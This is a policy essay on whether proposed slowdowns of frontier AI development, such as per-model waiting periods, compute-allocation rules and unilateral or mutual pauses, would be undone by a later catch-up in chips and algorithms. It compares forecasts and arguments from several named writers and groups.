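Lifland views the rule more favorably, though he would like a longer wait. His group's forecasting model suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The rule would therefore lengthen the gap between those two milestones by roughly one and a half to three months, whereas the catch-up argument implies that the gap would shrink.

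*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed a training run. The forecast for this kind of delay is very different. Lifland estimates that putting off a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks, while research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so about 94% of the delay disappears. He thinks the model slightly understates what the company gained, but the result is still close to full catch-up, and the forecast comes from a group that wants a pause.

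The comparison isn't quite fair, since the company delayed only one run, while the waiting period applies to every new model. Both figures are medians with wide ranges from a single model, and nobody has tested either. But the difference makes sense, because delaying one run leaves every other input free to improve, while a waiting period restricts the use of each new model to build the next, which is the thing most likely to make progress explosive.

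### The AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which Lifland's group published in August 2026, sets out four rules the US government could impose:

- Companies stop improving frontier models for a time, for example by spending all their compute on serving customers.
- They spend at least 70% on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable.
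- They may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- They stay below a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

Both rules would still allow some capabilities progress. Under the first, companies could generate training data for later, and people would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. Under the second, some of the safety research would also make AI more capable. The group assumes this is equivalent to spending another 5% of compute on capabilities, which doubles the share that goes to them. Publication is meant to discourage cheating, because a company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would be using it to help its competitors.

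The first two rules also let companies keep earning money from existing models. That makes the rules much easier for companies to accept, but it also means they can keep buying chips and switch them to training when the rules end. A pause that costs companies less money may therefore leave a larger backlog.

The group discusses this problem mainly for international agreements, where it expects unused compute to pile up like the "dry tinder" Christiano wrote about, and to cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapses. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. It considers the problem less important for a slowdown in the United States alone, which couldn't last long enough for much unused compute to build up. It puts America's lead over China at about four to eight months. But Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms, so the group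 estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. On these numbers, an American halt would cut China's speed to between a third and two thirds of what it is now, an indirect effect that makes a slowdown more useful.

The group prefers to slow AI near the dangerous point. A fixed split of compute does the opposite, gaining most of its time while AI is still fairly weak. The nine-month rule does better because it is most restrictive when new models speed up research the most. The group is confident that strict limits should begin once companies would rather fire all their human programmers than stop using AI, a point its members expect between 2027 and 2030. In August they disagreed about whether to start strict limits immediately, because starting early lengthens the time before that point but partly shortens the time after it.

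That is a mild form of the catch-up argument. The group responds that if everyone waits for the right moment, the government may change its mind, or people may not agree that the moment has come until it has passed. It therefore recommends trying a moderate version now, such as reserving 5% to 20% of compute for safety research, so that officials know how to run a stricter one later.

### Should one company stop alone?

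In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander argues against asking companies, employees and countries to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" whatever their rivals do. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Plan A is a global pause, which would be best but probably won't happen. Plan C is everything else, and stopping alone damages it because the most careful companies would lose their place at the front. In this summary, Alexander is worried about who leads, and stored-up chips and ideas play no part.

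In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) describes Plan C as careful companies building dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then using their lead to make it safe. He thinks this is equivalent to a cruder plan to race ahead because "we are the good guys". In 2023 Alexander himself criticised OpenAI for a plan that relied on companies behaving much better later on, and Plan C relies on that too. But Alexander treats Plan C as a fallback. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

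Plan C also depends on having a lead to use up. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. If so, a late pause by Anthropic alone would achieve very little, and stopping early would give up less than Alexander fears.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one frontier lab announces that it has stopped capability research and moves the staff to alignment and products. If other labs don't pause in response, the lab resumes training. Irving admits that companies may find a conditional promise harder to keep than an unconditional one, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing.

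Irving doesn't mention catch-up in his summary of the plan, but he leaves open whether the lab would stop only its frontier training runs or small-scale capabilities research as well, which affects catch-up. If it stopped only the training runs, its researchers would go on collecting ideas to use when training resumed. Stopping both would leave a smaller backlog of ideas, but the lab would fall further behind if no other lab followed its example.

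The five positions compare as follows:

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What could still build up | What its author says about catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | frontier companies, by law | chips, and ideas found with older models | nothing in explaining the rule |
| AI Futures Project's options | US companies first, then other countries | chips that serve customers meanwhile | a serious problem for international deals |
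| Carlsmith's stepwise approval | ideally all leading countries | algorithms | one of several possible harms |
| Alexander's mutual pause | everyone, or the most careful companies | depends on the terms | no part of the argument Mowshowitz summarises |
| Irving's conditional pause | one company at first | chips, and perhaps small-scale research | nothing in his summary |

### What if only a leaky pause is possible?

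Opponents of a slowdown can accept all this and still argue that governments won't enact the well-designed version. Limits on chips need the agreement of several governments, and the chip industry would fight the limits. Companies will accept rules that let them keep selling, and such rules resemble the pause that Belrose expected governments to enact. On this view, describing a better pause doesn't answer the catch-up argument, because only the narrow kind that invites catch-up is achievable.

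American competition law pushes in the same direction. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, considers a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it, others pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet set thresholds. The more firmly the companies commit to one another, the greater the legal risk. A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement, but this kind of pause also restrains development the least, since other companies can keep working.

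Companies' actions so far fit the objection. A 14-day wait and a six-week delay to one run are far smaller measures than a global halt to chip production.

But some leaky slowdowns carry little risk of catch-up. A six-week delay can do almost no harm because it achieves almost nothing. The bad case is a cap that lasts two or three years, doesn't restrict chips or algorithms, and then ends all at once. None of the five proposals looks like that, but a legislature could still produce it by passing a stricter plan without its difficult parts. Supporters of a slowdown should therefore decide in advance which parts are essential and whether they would oppose a bill that lacked them.

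Supporters also reply that a narrow pause can lead to a broader one. Irving says in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that one lab stopping makes it easier for others to stop. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* similarly argues that Anthropic's claim that it can't pause alone leaves out how other people would react if it did. Lifland wants the United States to pause, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have it resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

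Carlsmith gives an example of how this could work. Suppose you and a rival country both fear extinction. The risk is 50% if you rush ahead and build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. But if your rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you would probably rather hold back as well. Each side wants to do what the other does, so a convincing first move could change what both expect, although it wouldn't work on a government that thinks the danger is imaginary.

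There is also a little evidence that voluntary steps spread. Amodei reports that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let in outside evaluators, and a White House accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping its research, so rivals might do the same without agreeing to a pause.

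This reply also relies on an indirect effect, that other people will respond to a weak measure by adopting a stronger one. Its supporters have no better record of such predictions than people who warn about overhangs, so they can't reasonably demand strong evidence for catch-up and then assume that a pause will spread.

They can avoid relying on that prediction by choosing a first step that would be worth taking even if nobody followed. By Lifland's estimates, a waiting period for each new model meets this test because it lengthens the last stretch by itself. A three-year cap on the largest training runs may well fail it if the cap has a fixed end date and leaves chip production alone. If that cap were the only slowdown available, and nobody could explain how it would lead to anything better, the catch-up argument would be a good reason to reject it.
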